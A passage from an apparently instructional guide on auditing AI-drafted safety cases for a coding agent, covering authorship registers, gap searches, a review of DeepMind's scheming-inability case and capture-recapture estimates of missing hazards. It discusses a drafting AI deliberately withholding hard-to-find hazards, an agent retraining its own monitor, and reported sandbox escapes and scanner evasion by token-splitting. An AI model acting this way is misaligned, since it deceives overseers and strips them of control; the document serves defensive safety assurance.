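A more orderly process helps with the records but may still leave gaps. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool with fixed checkpoints, where engineers review the system description before the model proposes any hazards. On a limited manufacturing example, the tool produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts working alone.

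Siddique's three questions for assessors fit this audit with some changes:

- Which arrangement of people and AI governed each activity? The assessor answers separately for every decision, because a team may have drawn the boundary itself and left the severity ratings to the model.
- Is the AI capable enough for people to rely on reviewing its drafts? Test scores cannot settle this for a distrusted model, since a model that finds most hazards in a test could still withhold one in real work.
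- Where did the safety claims come from? If most of the hazards came from the AI and people only edited them, Siddique argues, the AI's ability limits the quality of the analysis.

Reviewers can raise that limit slightly, but for a distrusted AI it may be lower than you would expect from the AI's ability, because the AI may not have written down everything it found.

Clerical work also needs a grade. Siddique warns that deciding which tasks are clerical and which involve safety reasoning deserves review. A model told to "remove duplicates" decides which hazards are the same, even though the instruction looks clerical.

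### Searching the drafts for dropped hazards

Sometimes a person raised a hazard that later disappeared from the drafts. To find these cases, the assessor collects every hazard that people mentioned in workshop notes, comments, tickets and messages, then traces each one through the drafts. For each hazard missing from the final list, the assessor records the last version that contained it, the first that did not, who or what made the change, and any reason given.

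A keyword search is a poor way to trace hazards between drafts, because drafts often rename them. Tetteh and colleagues had a similar problem comparing analyses by different models. Their first method matched items by identifier and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same thing. A method based on shared words did better, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points below that of a method that compared meanings. To an assessor searching by keyword, many reworded hazards would appear to be missing. Similar wording can also hide a real loss if one entry has absorbed another. A person therefore has to read the versions side by side.

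In the coding agent's safety case, the model's first draft had 24 hazards, and hazard 11 was "the agent deletes files". Two days later an engineer added a 25th, "the agent alters security logs", and then asked the model to remove duplicates. The next draft had 24 hazards, and hazard 11 was "the agent alters or deletes files", with backups as its control. Nobody recorded a reason for the merger. The engineer approved the new draft and does not remember noticing the change.

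A hazard could easily have been dropped by accident if the list went through a dozen rounds of AI editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields. Even the best models of the time had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions, mostly through a few severe errors that they did not flag.

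The search does not find the retrained monitor, because nobody had ever written that hazard down.

### A register for the coding agent

The assessor records the results in a register, with one row per decision. In the invented case, the model produced its first draft on 3 March.

| Decision | What the assessor found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary and model | No diagram or description older than the 3 March draft | AI alone |
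| Losses that count | A manager's memo of 20 February lists outages, leaked data and wasted computing | People first |
| Hazard list | All 24 entries began in the model's draft; an engineer's 25th disappeared in a merger | Reviewed draft |
| Severity ranking | Ratings were in the first draft; no comments or minutes discuss them | AI alone |
| Decomposition into claims | Engineers reworded the model's outline | Reviewed draft |
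| Acceptance criteria | The model proposed the figures and the manager approved them by email | Reviewed draft |
| Choice of tests | For claim 9, an engineer saved her own plan before opening the model's; for the rest, she edited the model's plans | Parallel for claim 9, otherwise reviewed draft |
| Defeaters raised and closed | Only the model's summary, which credits "the team" | AI alone |

One engineer recalls listing hazards on paper before she opened the model's draft. Her recollection is not enough on its own, but if she finds a dated page, the assessor can compare it with the 24 entries and reconsider the grade.

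A good grade for one decision does not make up for a bad grade for a decision above it. The engineer chose the tests for claim 9 independently, which is a reason to trust the result, but claim 9 itself came from the model's outline. A grade of "people first" also does not mean that people decided well. The manager's memo does not list losing the ability to observe the agent as a loss, so the model may have overlooked the monitor for an innocent reason. The upper rows will matter most when the company chooses between a repair and a restart.

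### What standards and developers disclose

Standards bodies have recognised AI-assisted safety work for some time. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI used to design and develop safety functions, as well as AI used inside them. A newer series, TS 22440, adds AI used to verify safety functions, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed ISO 22440 as a draft in June and cited its Annex C, which covers classifying and qualifying AI tools.

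Qualifying a tool means showing that engineers can depend on it for a stated task. Siddique objects that the draft annex treats AI output as correct or incorrect and focuses on whether people can catch the errors. Under this approach, a plausible hazard list with one entry missing would not count as a malfunction. Siddique proposes that companies qualify the whole workflow, including who worked first and who saw what. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) is closer to what an audit needs. It recommends extending configuration management, the control of versions and changes, to AI application tools so that engineers can trace the tools' work.

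Some AI developers now disclose how they used a model in its own assessment. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety and capabilities, Anthropic wrote that it had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems that measure it, but judged the risk not significant because its training practices were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

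*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that the card admits this circularity without resolving it. The objection has some force, because a lack of evidence is less reassuring if the model helped repair the tests that would have supplied it. But Anthropic also used outside testers, and the card gives two named officers the final decision on safety level. The disclosed work mostly concerns evidence, so the danger is that the evidence was compromised. The passage does not identify the fixes, so a reader who later distrusted Opus 4.6 could not tell from it which results to repeat.

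Anthropic gave a later model a different role. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company let Claude Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the company's draft August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model declared its conflict of interest and made three criticisms, including that one section was too reassuring, and Anthropic published them. If people wrote that draft, this order is safer than having an AI write first, because Anthropic could later discard the review and still have the people's assessment.

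The August report also corrected an omission in Anthropic's February report, which had not considered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Filters against biological-weapons misuse had been off on those platforms since May 2025. Anthropic has since raised its February risk rating from very low to low. The Next Web does not say who decided what the February report would cover, or whether a model helped. An assessor would need to know both for the first row of a register.

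## Checking the hazard list and argument for gaps

The register shows the company which decisions to doubt, but not what those decisions left out. An assessor can look for gaps by comparing the hazard list and argument with the running system, known incidents and the strongest objections people can write. These checks take less work than a new hazard analysis and can start at once.

### The 2026 review of a DeepMind safety case

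The closest published example is a review of a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need two things to cause such harm: the stealth of a highly skilled person, and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind used test results to claim that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

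*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, which reviewer Robin Bloomfield helped create. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they worked from published documents.

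The reviewers found gaps in the case's coverage. DeepMind's safety framework assessed misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment as separate risks, so it could miss a combination of them, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. The framework also did not cover mistakes or the interaction of many agents, which DeepMind had named as sources of risk in other work.

The reviewers could not find out how DeepMind had arrived at its hazards. In an established safety industry, they would expect a hazard log recording each hazard's causes, consequences and severity, along with an argument that the log is complete. DeepMind had published three informal threat models, covering sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers did not see any fuller hazard documents, if DeepMind had them.

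The reviewers therefore mapped their own risk pathways, the routes by which an AI used inside Google could cause severe harm, and compared them with DeepMind's. Some pathways began long before the harm. For example, a model could weaken the tools that test and monitor its successors, which resembles the hazard missing from the coding agent's list. Engineers could also rely on models so heavily that they stopped understanding their own systems. Other pathways began with an employee's mistake, such as testing an agent in a sandbox with a privileged account and open internet access. In three scenarios of this kind, the reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help the AI but were not necessary. If they are right, Gemini could cause severe harm without either ability.

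The reviewers also looked for historical counter-examples. DeepMind assumes that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and concludes that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. But two software failures caused large losses without skilled concealment. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

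CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make such a change deliberately and get it past the usual checks. That would take some stealth, though perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed.

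Two of the reviewers then went through the argument claim by claim. Each took one branch, then criticised the other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. Several of the new ones concern the system around the model. For example, a prompt or a stored file might supply knowledge that DeepMind's tests required Gemini to work out for itself.

The six reviewers had noticed many of these problems on a first reading, when each wrote down doubts separately. When they reread those notes at the end, they found a few significant points that nobody had developed, including that an AI doesn't need stealth if nobody monitors it effectively. An assessor should also keep the first notes and check them at the end for points that were dropped. The review cannot show what share of the gaps the reviewers found.

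### Rebuilding the system model

DeepMind's tests covered the language model by itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues modelled a system with 11 components, including the language model, memory, tools, access controls, monitors, logs and the people who assign and review the work.

The coding agent's assessor can build a similar model from code, permissions and configuration, without using the drafting AI's description. These records show what each component can reach. The assessor lists every component and connection, with either the hazard that covers it or a reason it has none. Here is part of the result for the invented case.

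| Connection | Where the assessor found it | Hazard, or reason for none |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can write to production repositories | Repository permissions | Hazard 9: unapproved code |
| The agent can start jobs on the cluster | Scheduler settings | Hazard 17: oversized jobs |
| The cluster sends usage totals to the finance team | Reporting script | None: totals only, and the agent cannot edit the script |
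| The agent can write to the merge gate's settings | Repository permissions | Blank |
| The agent can write to research repositories | Repository permissions | Blank |
| A cluster job can replace the monitor with a newly trained version | Deployment script | Blank |

Together with the agent's permission to start jobs, the last two connections form a path from the agent to its own monitor, which is the hazard missing from the list. Each connection looks harmless separately, because the agent is supposed to edit research code and engineers retrain the monitor routinely. The assessor should therefore trace whole paths, especially those that start at the agent and end at one of the three controls. A short program can list the paths, but a person has to judge what could happen along them.

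Configuration files don't show how people behave. They record that someone must approve a merge, but not that some approvers approve hundreds a day without reading them. The assessor needs to interview the people who assign work, review it and can stop it. If the agent could edit a configuration file, the assessor should also check the file's settings on the live system.

### From "these hazards" to "all hazards"

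A single word can hide a gap in the argument. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives an example whose top claim covers "all identified hazards". The word "identified" limits the claim to the 21 hazards on the list.

The assessor marks every step that moves from a list to a general conclusion and asks why the list is complete. The coding agent's case has at least three such steps:

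- The top claim moves from 24 hazards to the safety of the agent.
- The claim about training jobs moves from cost and access to data to everything a job can affect.
- Claim 9 moves from 400 attempted merges to every merge the agent might attempt.

Different steps in the argument need different evidence that nothing is missing. For training jobs, the assessor can read the scheduler's code, list everything a job can produce and compare that list with the two branches in the case. This would show that the case has no branch for a changed model. The assessor can't get a list of the system's hazards from code, so the top claim needs evidence that someone other than the drafting AI searched for them thoroughly. The existing side-claim cites a systematic analysis, but the company has no record of people carrying one out.

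Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also expect an argument to justify the assumption that its sub-claims do not interact. This matters for claims 9 and 17, because the agent cannot retrain its monitor without both the merge gate's exemption for research code and the quota's allowance for small jobs.

### Guide words and empty cells

Guide words are standard prompts for the ways an action can go wrong. The assessor lists the actions by which one person or component directs or limits another (control actions) and applies each guide word to each action. In the grid below, a hazard number means the hazard list covers the problem.

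| Control action | Absent | Too early | Too long | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves a merge | Hazard 9 | Empty | Empty | Hazard 10 |
| The monitor alerts an engineer | Hazard 20 | Not applicable | Hazard 21 | Empty |
| The scheduler stops an oversized job | Hazard 17 | Hazard 18 | Not applicable | Hazard 19 |
| The cluster installs a retrained monitor | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

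An empty cell may not be a missed hazard, but several of these are worrying. If a person approves a merge too early, or the approval stays valid for too long, the agent can add code that nobody has read. An alert sent to the wrong recipient might reach a channel that the agent can read, and the agent would then learn what the monitor detects.

The bottom row appears only because the assessor had already rebuilt the system model. The drafting AI's description treated retraining as maintenance, so a grid based on it would have three rows and nothing to show that a fourth was missing. The hazard-analysis tool that Tetteh and colleagues built has the same weakness.

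Four guide words will also miss some failures. An approver may act on the right merge at the right time but rely on a false summary that the agent wrote. The assessor can add "based on false information" as a fifth column.

### Testing the list against documented incidents

The assessor can use known incidents to check for hazards without imagining them. For each incident, the assessor asks whether the list would have contained it before it happened.

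In July 2026, OpenAI described a sandbox escape in which a model that was supposed to post only to Slack opened a public request on GitHub.

To apply this to the coding agent, the assessor generalizes the incident: an agent can get around the limits on where it may send its work and make that work public. Hazard 14 covers a leaked access key, but none of the 24 hazards covers the agent publishing the company's code.

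The assessor should accept an entry only if it names the cause of an incident closely enough that the control listed for that entry would have acted. If hazard 22 is "the agent misuses its access", it arguably covers the GitHub incident, but it is too vague for an engineer to design a control from.

The drafting AI wrote its list in March, so the company cannot fault it for not knowing about an incident that OpenAI described in July. However, this kind of failure was foreseeable. In a paper dated 27 April, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues described an agent that uses a badly configured sandbox to send credentials outside the company. The company now has to deal with the hazard, whatever the reason for the omission.

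The assessor can also test the hazard list against hypothetical incidents. The same reviewers warned that several copies of a model might combine their permissions to do what no single copy could, though they were unsure whether the copies could communicate. Suppose copies of an agent combined their permissions to attack another company. The invented company runs dozens of copies of its agent at once, but none of its 24 hazards involves more than one copy, so the list would miss this incident.

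The assessor can repeat the test with other cases, such as the OpenAI agent that split an access token in two to get it past a scanner, and with the company's own near misses. A failure reveals a definite gap, but a pass is weaker evidence because the public hears only of incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. A drafting AI could also make its list look thorough by including every famous incident while leaving out a hazard that nobody had written about.

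### Auditing defeaters and writing a counter-case

The defeaters already in the case need checking too, since a weak one can take the place of a strong one. The assessor can hide them from two engineers and ask the engineers to write their own doubts about each claim, inference and piece of evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest that reviewers might judge the remaining risks for themselves before reading the developer's assessment.

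The only recorded defeater for claim 9 is that the merge gate might fail under heavy load, and the load test is a good answer to it. Two engineers who have not seen this defeater might write that the agent can change the gate's settings, or that approvers do not read the code. The load test does not address either doubt, so the assessor should reopen the claim.

People inside the company may share the same blind spots, so Barrett and colleagues recommend using outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the reasoning.

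A counter-case joins such doubts into an argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the system is unsafe. For the coding agent, the top claim could be that the agent can weaken its monitor without anyone's approval. It would need four supporting claims:

- The agent can edit the monitor's training code. The repository permissions show this.
- The agent can start the job that retrains the monitor. The scheduler settings show this.
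- The cluster installs the new monitor without a human check. The deployment script shows this.
- A small change to the training code can make the monitor miss misconduct. Engineers would have to test this on a copy.

If all four are true, a route to harm exists. The company would still have to judge how likely the agent is to take that route, but could no longer rely on the 24 hazards alone.

The DeepMind reviewers wrote three counter-cases with a more modest aim, which was to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion rather than to prove that Gemini would cause severe harm. They challenged the use of test results, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how DeepMind manages safety as an organisation. In the first counter-case, they examined 11 tests of situational awareness and found that nine depended on the same ability, noticing that a task required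 a change to a configuration file. They concluded that DeepMind had about three distinct tests. Such a counter-case can be enough to stop a company from relying on a safety case, but it gives engineers less help in deciding what to fix.

Feakins and colleagues object to a related idea, the "risk case", which authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected. They say its designers meant it to replace the safety case, so the objection has less force against a counter-case that an assessor uses to test an existing safety case.

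### Whether a confidence score reacts to a missing hazard

Calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves may not be a reliable way for a company to avoid some of this work. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for doing so. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine methods. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no example they could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

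In one test, Graydon and Holloway varied an example by Zhao and colleagues in which engineers are 90% confident that they have eliminated two hazards and 85% confident that the hazard list is complete. The method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in completeness to 99.9%, then cut it to 0.1%, and the result barely changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that completeness is a side-claim, and that assessors should multiply their confidence in the other claims by their confidence in it. The table compares the two calculations.

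| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao's method | Confidence in safety, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

The figures from Zhao's method fit the formula 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × *d*), where *d* is the probability that the list is incomplete. Even if the assessors were certain the list was incomplete, their confidence in safety would still be 86.4%. Multiplying gives much more sensible results. In Assurance 2.0, assessors would not reach the calculation in the last row, because they must first judge every claim and side-claim to be true.

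But multiplying helps only if the assessor already has doubts. An assessor who trusts the coding agent's list will put its completeness at 99.9% and get a high score, even if the list omits the retrained monitor.

Leaving out a hazard can even raise the score. Suppose the assessors are 99.8% confident in each of the 24 claims. They would be only 10% confident in a 25th claim, that the agent cannot weaken its monitor, because no control prevents it from doing so. Multiplying the 24 figures gives about 95%, and including the 25th cuts the result to under 10%. Averaging the 24 figures gives 99.8%, and including the 25th lowers the result only to 96.2%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would stop the calculation at the 25th claim, but only if somebody had written that claim.

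Graydon and Holloway also tested what happens when analysts merge hazards. They applied a method by Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards, one of which had very poor evidence. The rating of support for safety was 0.765 out of 1, which was high enough for acceptance and close to the 0.801 the method produced when the evidence for that hazard was good. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. The rating fell to 0.079, low enough for rejection, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

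Bloomfield and Rushby consider such examples contrived. They argue that hazards usually divide naturally, and that assessors would have different confidence in a large claim than in its parts. Their answer is fair when honest engineers choose the division, but a drafting AI that wanted a good score could choose whichever division produced one. An assessor who uses such a method should therefore recalculate with the hazards grouped differently.

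A questionnaire about how people made the list is no safer. Nair and colleagues propose four questions for judging a hazard log, covering whether an independent person checked it, whether the company named the responsible manager, who attended the workshops, and whether records of their competence exist. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one writing the log and the other checking it. The log could still earn the top rating, because a record of incompetence counts as information about competence. The coding agent's list might also score well if qualified people attended a meeting and approved the model's draft.

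### What the checks inherit from the drafting AI

An assessor who has read the safety case can carry its categories into a new system model. The drafting AI described the monitor as a control. If the assessor also sorts components into controls and things to protect, they can easily ask only whether the monitor will catch the agent, and mark the connection between the two as covered without asking what the agent could do to the monitor.

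The other checks carry the same risk. Assessors apply guide words only to the control actions they have listed, and people who write defeaters usually start from claims the drafting AI chose. The incident test also depends on how the assessor words the incident. Someone who has just read 24 hazards about a single agent may describe a joint attack by several copies as the work of one agent and overlook the coordination.

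The DeepMind reviewers had read the safety case before they developed their own risk pathways. They also rated their scenarios by whether the AI would need stealth or situational awareness, the two abilities DeepMind had built its argument on. This made sense because they were testing that argument, but people who had started from Google's systems alone might have grouped the dangers differently. Even if the coding agent's assessor finds no more gaps, the company cannot put much trust in the list until people who have not seen the case have searched for hazards themselves.

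## Repeating hazard identification blind and estimating what is still missing

In a blind hazard analysis, people who have not seen the existing list or argument search for hazards themselves. The company with the coding agent can use one to check its list of 24 hazards. Any hazard that only the new team lists is a gap in the old list, and the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. If the company abandons the old safety case, it can base a new one on the team's list.

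### Setting up the blind analysis

The two engineers who edited the model's draft cannot join the team, nor can the manager who approved the case or the assessor who searched it for gaps. In a small company, this may exclude most of the people who understand the agent. Those excluded can still explain how the system works, but they should answer the team's questions in writing so that someone can remove hints about the old list. Similarly, the programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) sent questions by email so that nobody could give anything away in conversation.

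The team needs people with different strengths. Siddique divides competence in safety work into knowledge of the field, knowledge of standards, operating experience, understanding of the setting, and judgement, and argues that no one person is strongest in all five. For the coding agent, the team might include a safety engineer, someone who runs the cluster, someone who approves merges, and an outsider who has investigated incidents involving other agents.

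The team receives the code, permissions, configuration, incident records and a statement of what the agent is for. It also receives the manager's memo on losses, which was written before the AI's draft, and may add losses that the memo leaves out. The assessor withholds the AI's system description and the old test plans, whose headings would reveal the claims. The assessor also withholds their own system model, because they read the case before building it.

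The company sets the team's working hours beforehand and does not cut them later. Each member first lists hazards alone. The team then merges the lists, giving a cause, an event and a loss for each hazard. It dates and signs the merged list and leaves a copy with someone outside the project before seeing the old list. If the old list prompts someone to think of another hazard, the company should add it to the safety case but leave it out of the comparison.

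### Deciding when two entries match

Two entries describe the same hazard if they lead to the same loss and the same control would prevent both. This rule works better than comparing words. For example, the team might write "the agent alters security logs", which sounds like hazard 11, "the agent alters or deletes files". The team's entry is new, because the backups used for hazard 11 would not deal with it. "A huge job starves other users of computing time" matches the old hazard about oversized jobs, because the quota prevents both.

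The lists may also differ in their level of detail. Siddique says that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system, partly because they would divide the system differently. The assessor should keep the original lists and rewrite both at the same level of detail before anyone counts matches. Two people who worked on neither list can then match the entries independently and record the doubtful pairs.

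In the invented example, the team lists 30 hazards, and 18 of them match hazards on the old list. The 12 new ones include the retrained monitor and the altered security logs.

### Two hospital teams with the same blind spot

Separate teams can produce very different lists and still miss the same thing. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports on two groups of hospital staff who separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups worked in different hospitals within one English health service trust, used the same method and mapped the same main steps. But they did not reach similar conclusions about possible failures or their severity, according to a summary of an earlier paper on the experiment published by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

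Shebl and colleagues compared the groups' work with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the groups had identified. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions with the wrong route for the drug. Neither group had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

Twenty-two reports are too few to measure how much such teams miss, and staff do not report every incident. But the groups shared a blind spot even though they disagreed. The guide word "absent" might have prompted both to consider a dose that nobody gave. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use sources besides their own experience, so the coding agent's blind team should have the incident records.

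### Estimating how many hazards are on neither list

The blind team found 30 hazards, including 18 of the 24 on the old list, or 75%. If those 30 are also 75% of all the hazards, the total is 40. The two lists together contain 24 + 30 − 18 = 36 hazards, which leaves about four on neither.

Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If the first list has *a* hazards, the second has *b*, and they share *m*, the estimated total is

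a × b / m = 24 × 30 / 18 = 40

The formula comes from the overlap expected by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to test whether programs fail independently. If one program fails *a* of *T* tests and another fails *b*, they should both fail *a* × *b* / *T* tests by chance. For hazards, the assessor knows the overlap but not *T*, the total number of hazards, and so rearranges the formula to estimate *T*.

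With short lists, the simple formula tends to give totals that are too high. Chapman's correction, published in 1951, reduces this error:

(a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 25 × 31 / 19 − 1 = 39.8

The usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.8, and so a rough 95% range of 34 to 45 hazards. The company already knows of 36, so this range implies that between zero and nine are missing. But zero is unlikely. If every total from 36 upwards seemed equally plausible beforehand, the merged list has only about a 3% chance of being complete. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the missing hazards are, and one of them could be the worst in the system.

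A few doubtful matches can change the result noticeably.

| Shared hazards | Hazards on at least one list | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 7 |
| 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 34 | 36 | 2 |

The assessor should therefore report the range of estimates that the doubtful pairs allow. The matching rule also needs to be written down before the count, because a loose rule makes the old list look more complete.

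Both lists must cover the same version of the system. The model wrote its list in March. If three of the team's new hazards come from a tool that the company installed in May, the model could not have listed them. Without those three, the estimate is 24 × 27 / 18 = 36. The company still has to deal with all 30 of the team's hazards.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and researchers estimate how many defects they all missed. In studies where researchers already knew the defects, the estimates were usually too low. They could be much too low with only a few inspectors, which matters here because the coding agent's assessor has only two lists.

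### If the AI withheld hazards on purpose

The estimate can still be correct when the drafting AI has deliberately withheld hazards. Suppose the AI knew all 40 hazards, listed 24 and withheld 16. A team that finds 75% of each group will find 18 of the listed hazards and 12 of the withheld ones, 30 in total, and the estimate will be 40. This holds however the AI chose its 24, provided that its choice was unrelated to how easily the team finds a hazard.

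The estimate is too low if the AI withheld hazards that are hard for people to find. The next table shows a system with 50 hazards, 15 of them hard to find. The AI lists none of those 15, and the team finds only two.

| Hazards | True number | On the AI's list | On the team's list | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 2 |
| Hard | 15 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
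| All | 50 | 24 | 30 | 19 | 15 |

The assessor has two lists, of 24 and 30 hazards, that share 19, and estimates a total of 24 × 30 / 19, or about 38. The lists contain 35 different hazards between them, so the estimate suggests that three are missing, when 15 actually are. Chapman's formula gives a 95% range of about 33 to 42, which does not include the true total of 50. The range allows for luck in what the team found, but not for hazards that the team was unlikely to find.

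An AI hiding hazards would have reason to choose ones that are hard to find, because a reviewer might notice an obvious gap. An AI could also miss such hazards through ignorance, because its training data may contain little about hazards that people rarely think of. If the AI instead left out hazards that people find especially easily, the estimate would be too high. An estimate that is too high leads to some unnecessary searching, but one that is too low could lead the company to stop searching too soon, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

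### What a third list adds

With two lists, the assessor cannot test whether they are independent. Comparing them gives three counts: the hazards on both lists, on the first only and on the second only. The assessor needs all three to estimate the total number of hazards and the share that each list found, so no data remain to test independence.

With a third list, the company can estimate the total from different pairs of lists and check whether the estimates agree. In the system with 50 hazards, it could get this list from a second blind team with the same strengths as the first. It could also have someone trace paths through the code and permissions. Suppose the tracing finds half of all hazards, regardless of how hard they are for people to spot.

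| Lists compared | Sizes | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and first team | 24 and 30 | 19 | 38 |
| AI and second team | 24 and 30 | 19 | 38 |
| First and second teams | 30 and 30 | 23 | 39 |
| AI and path tracing | 24 and 25 | 12 | 50 |
| First team and path tracing | 30 and 25 | 15 | 50 |

If the second team had also produced the third list, the estimates would all agree and all be wrong. Path tracing exposes the error here because it does not depend on what people find easy to imagine. Every real method finds some hazards more easily than others, and path tracing would do badly with hazards such as tired approvers. But a large disagreement between the estimates from different pairs of lists would still be a sign that at least two of the company's lists share a blind spot.

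The assessor already has part of a third list from the earlier search for gaps. Suppose that search found six hazards missing from the old list, and the blind team, which did not know about them, found only two of the six. The team found 75% of the hazards that the AI listed but apparently only a third of those the AI left out. If so, the team's 12 new hazards represent about 36 omissions, and the total is closer to 60 than to 40. Six hazards are too few for a reliable estimate, but the comparison takes almost no extra work.

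### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. This works best if the programs fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, then ran a million tests on each version.

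Most of the programs were very reliable, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. The published statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved both universities. One of these faults closely resembles a missing hazard. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce such faults.

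Findings about students writing a short program apply only roughly to engineers listing hazards. But people with similar training may overlook similar hazards, so the company should not assume that a team from another office, or a firm of consultants, is independent just because it has never seen the old list. Using a different method, or people with a different kind of experience, is likely to help more.

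### Using another AI as the independent analyst

A second AI would be cheaper than a blind team and could start immediately. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by AI agents using models from several developers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

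Many of the programs contained the same geometry error, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

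Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. If hazard analysis is similar, two models may be most likely to miss the same hazards when those hazards are unusual.

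Researchers have found similar overlaps outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three 2024-generation models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

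These tasks had right answers, whereas a hazard list is open-ended. Kim and colleagues cite a study closer to hazard analysis, in which Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. None of these studies counted missing hazards, so the size of the problem in hazard analysis is unknown.

Choosing a model from another developer may help, but the company cannot rely on it. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an AI judge from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges' errors did not consistently differ by model family. Training a second copy of a model with a different random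 seed added little.

The effect on capture-recapture could be large. Suppose 40 hazards exist and the drafting AI listed 24. A second AI also lists 24, including 20 of the first AI's hazards and only four of the other 16. The estimated total number of hazards is 24 × 24 / 20, or about 29. The two lists together contain 28, so the assessor would conclude that about one hazard was missing when 12 were.

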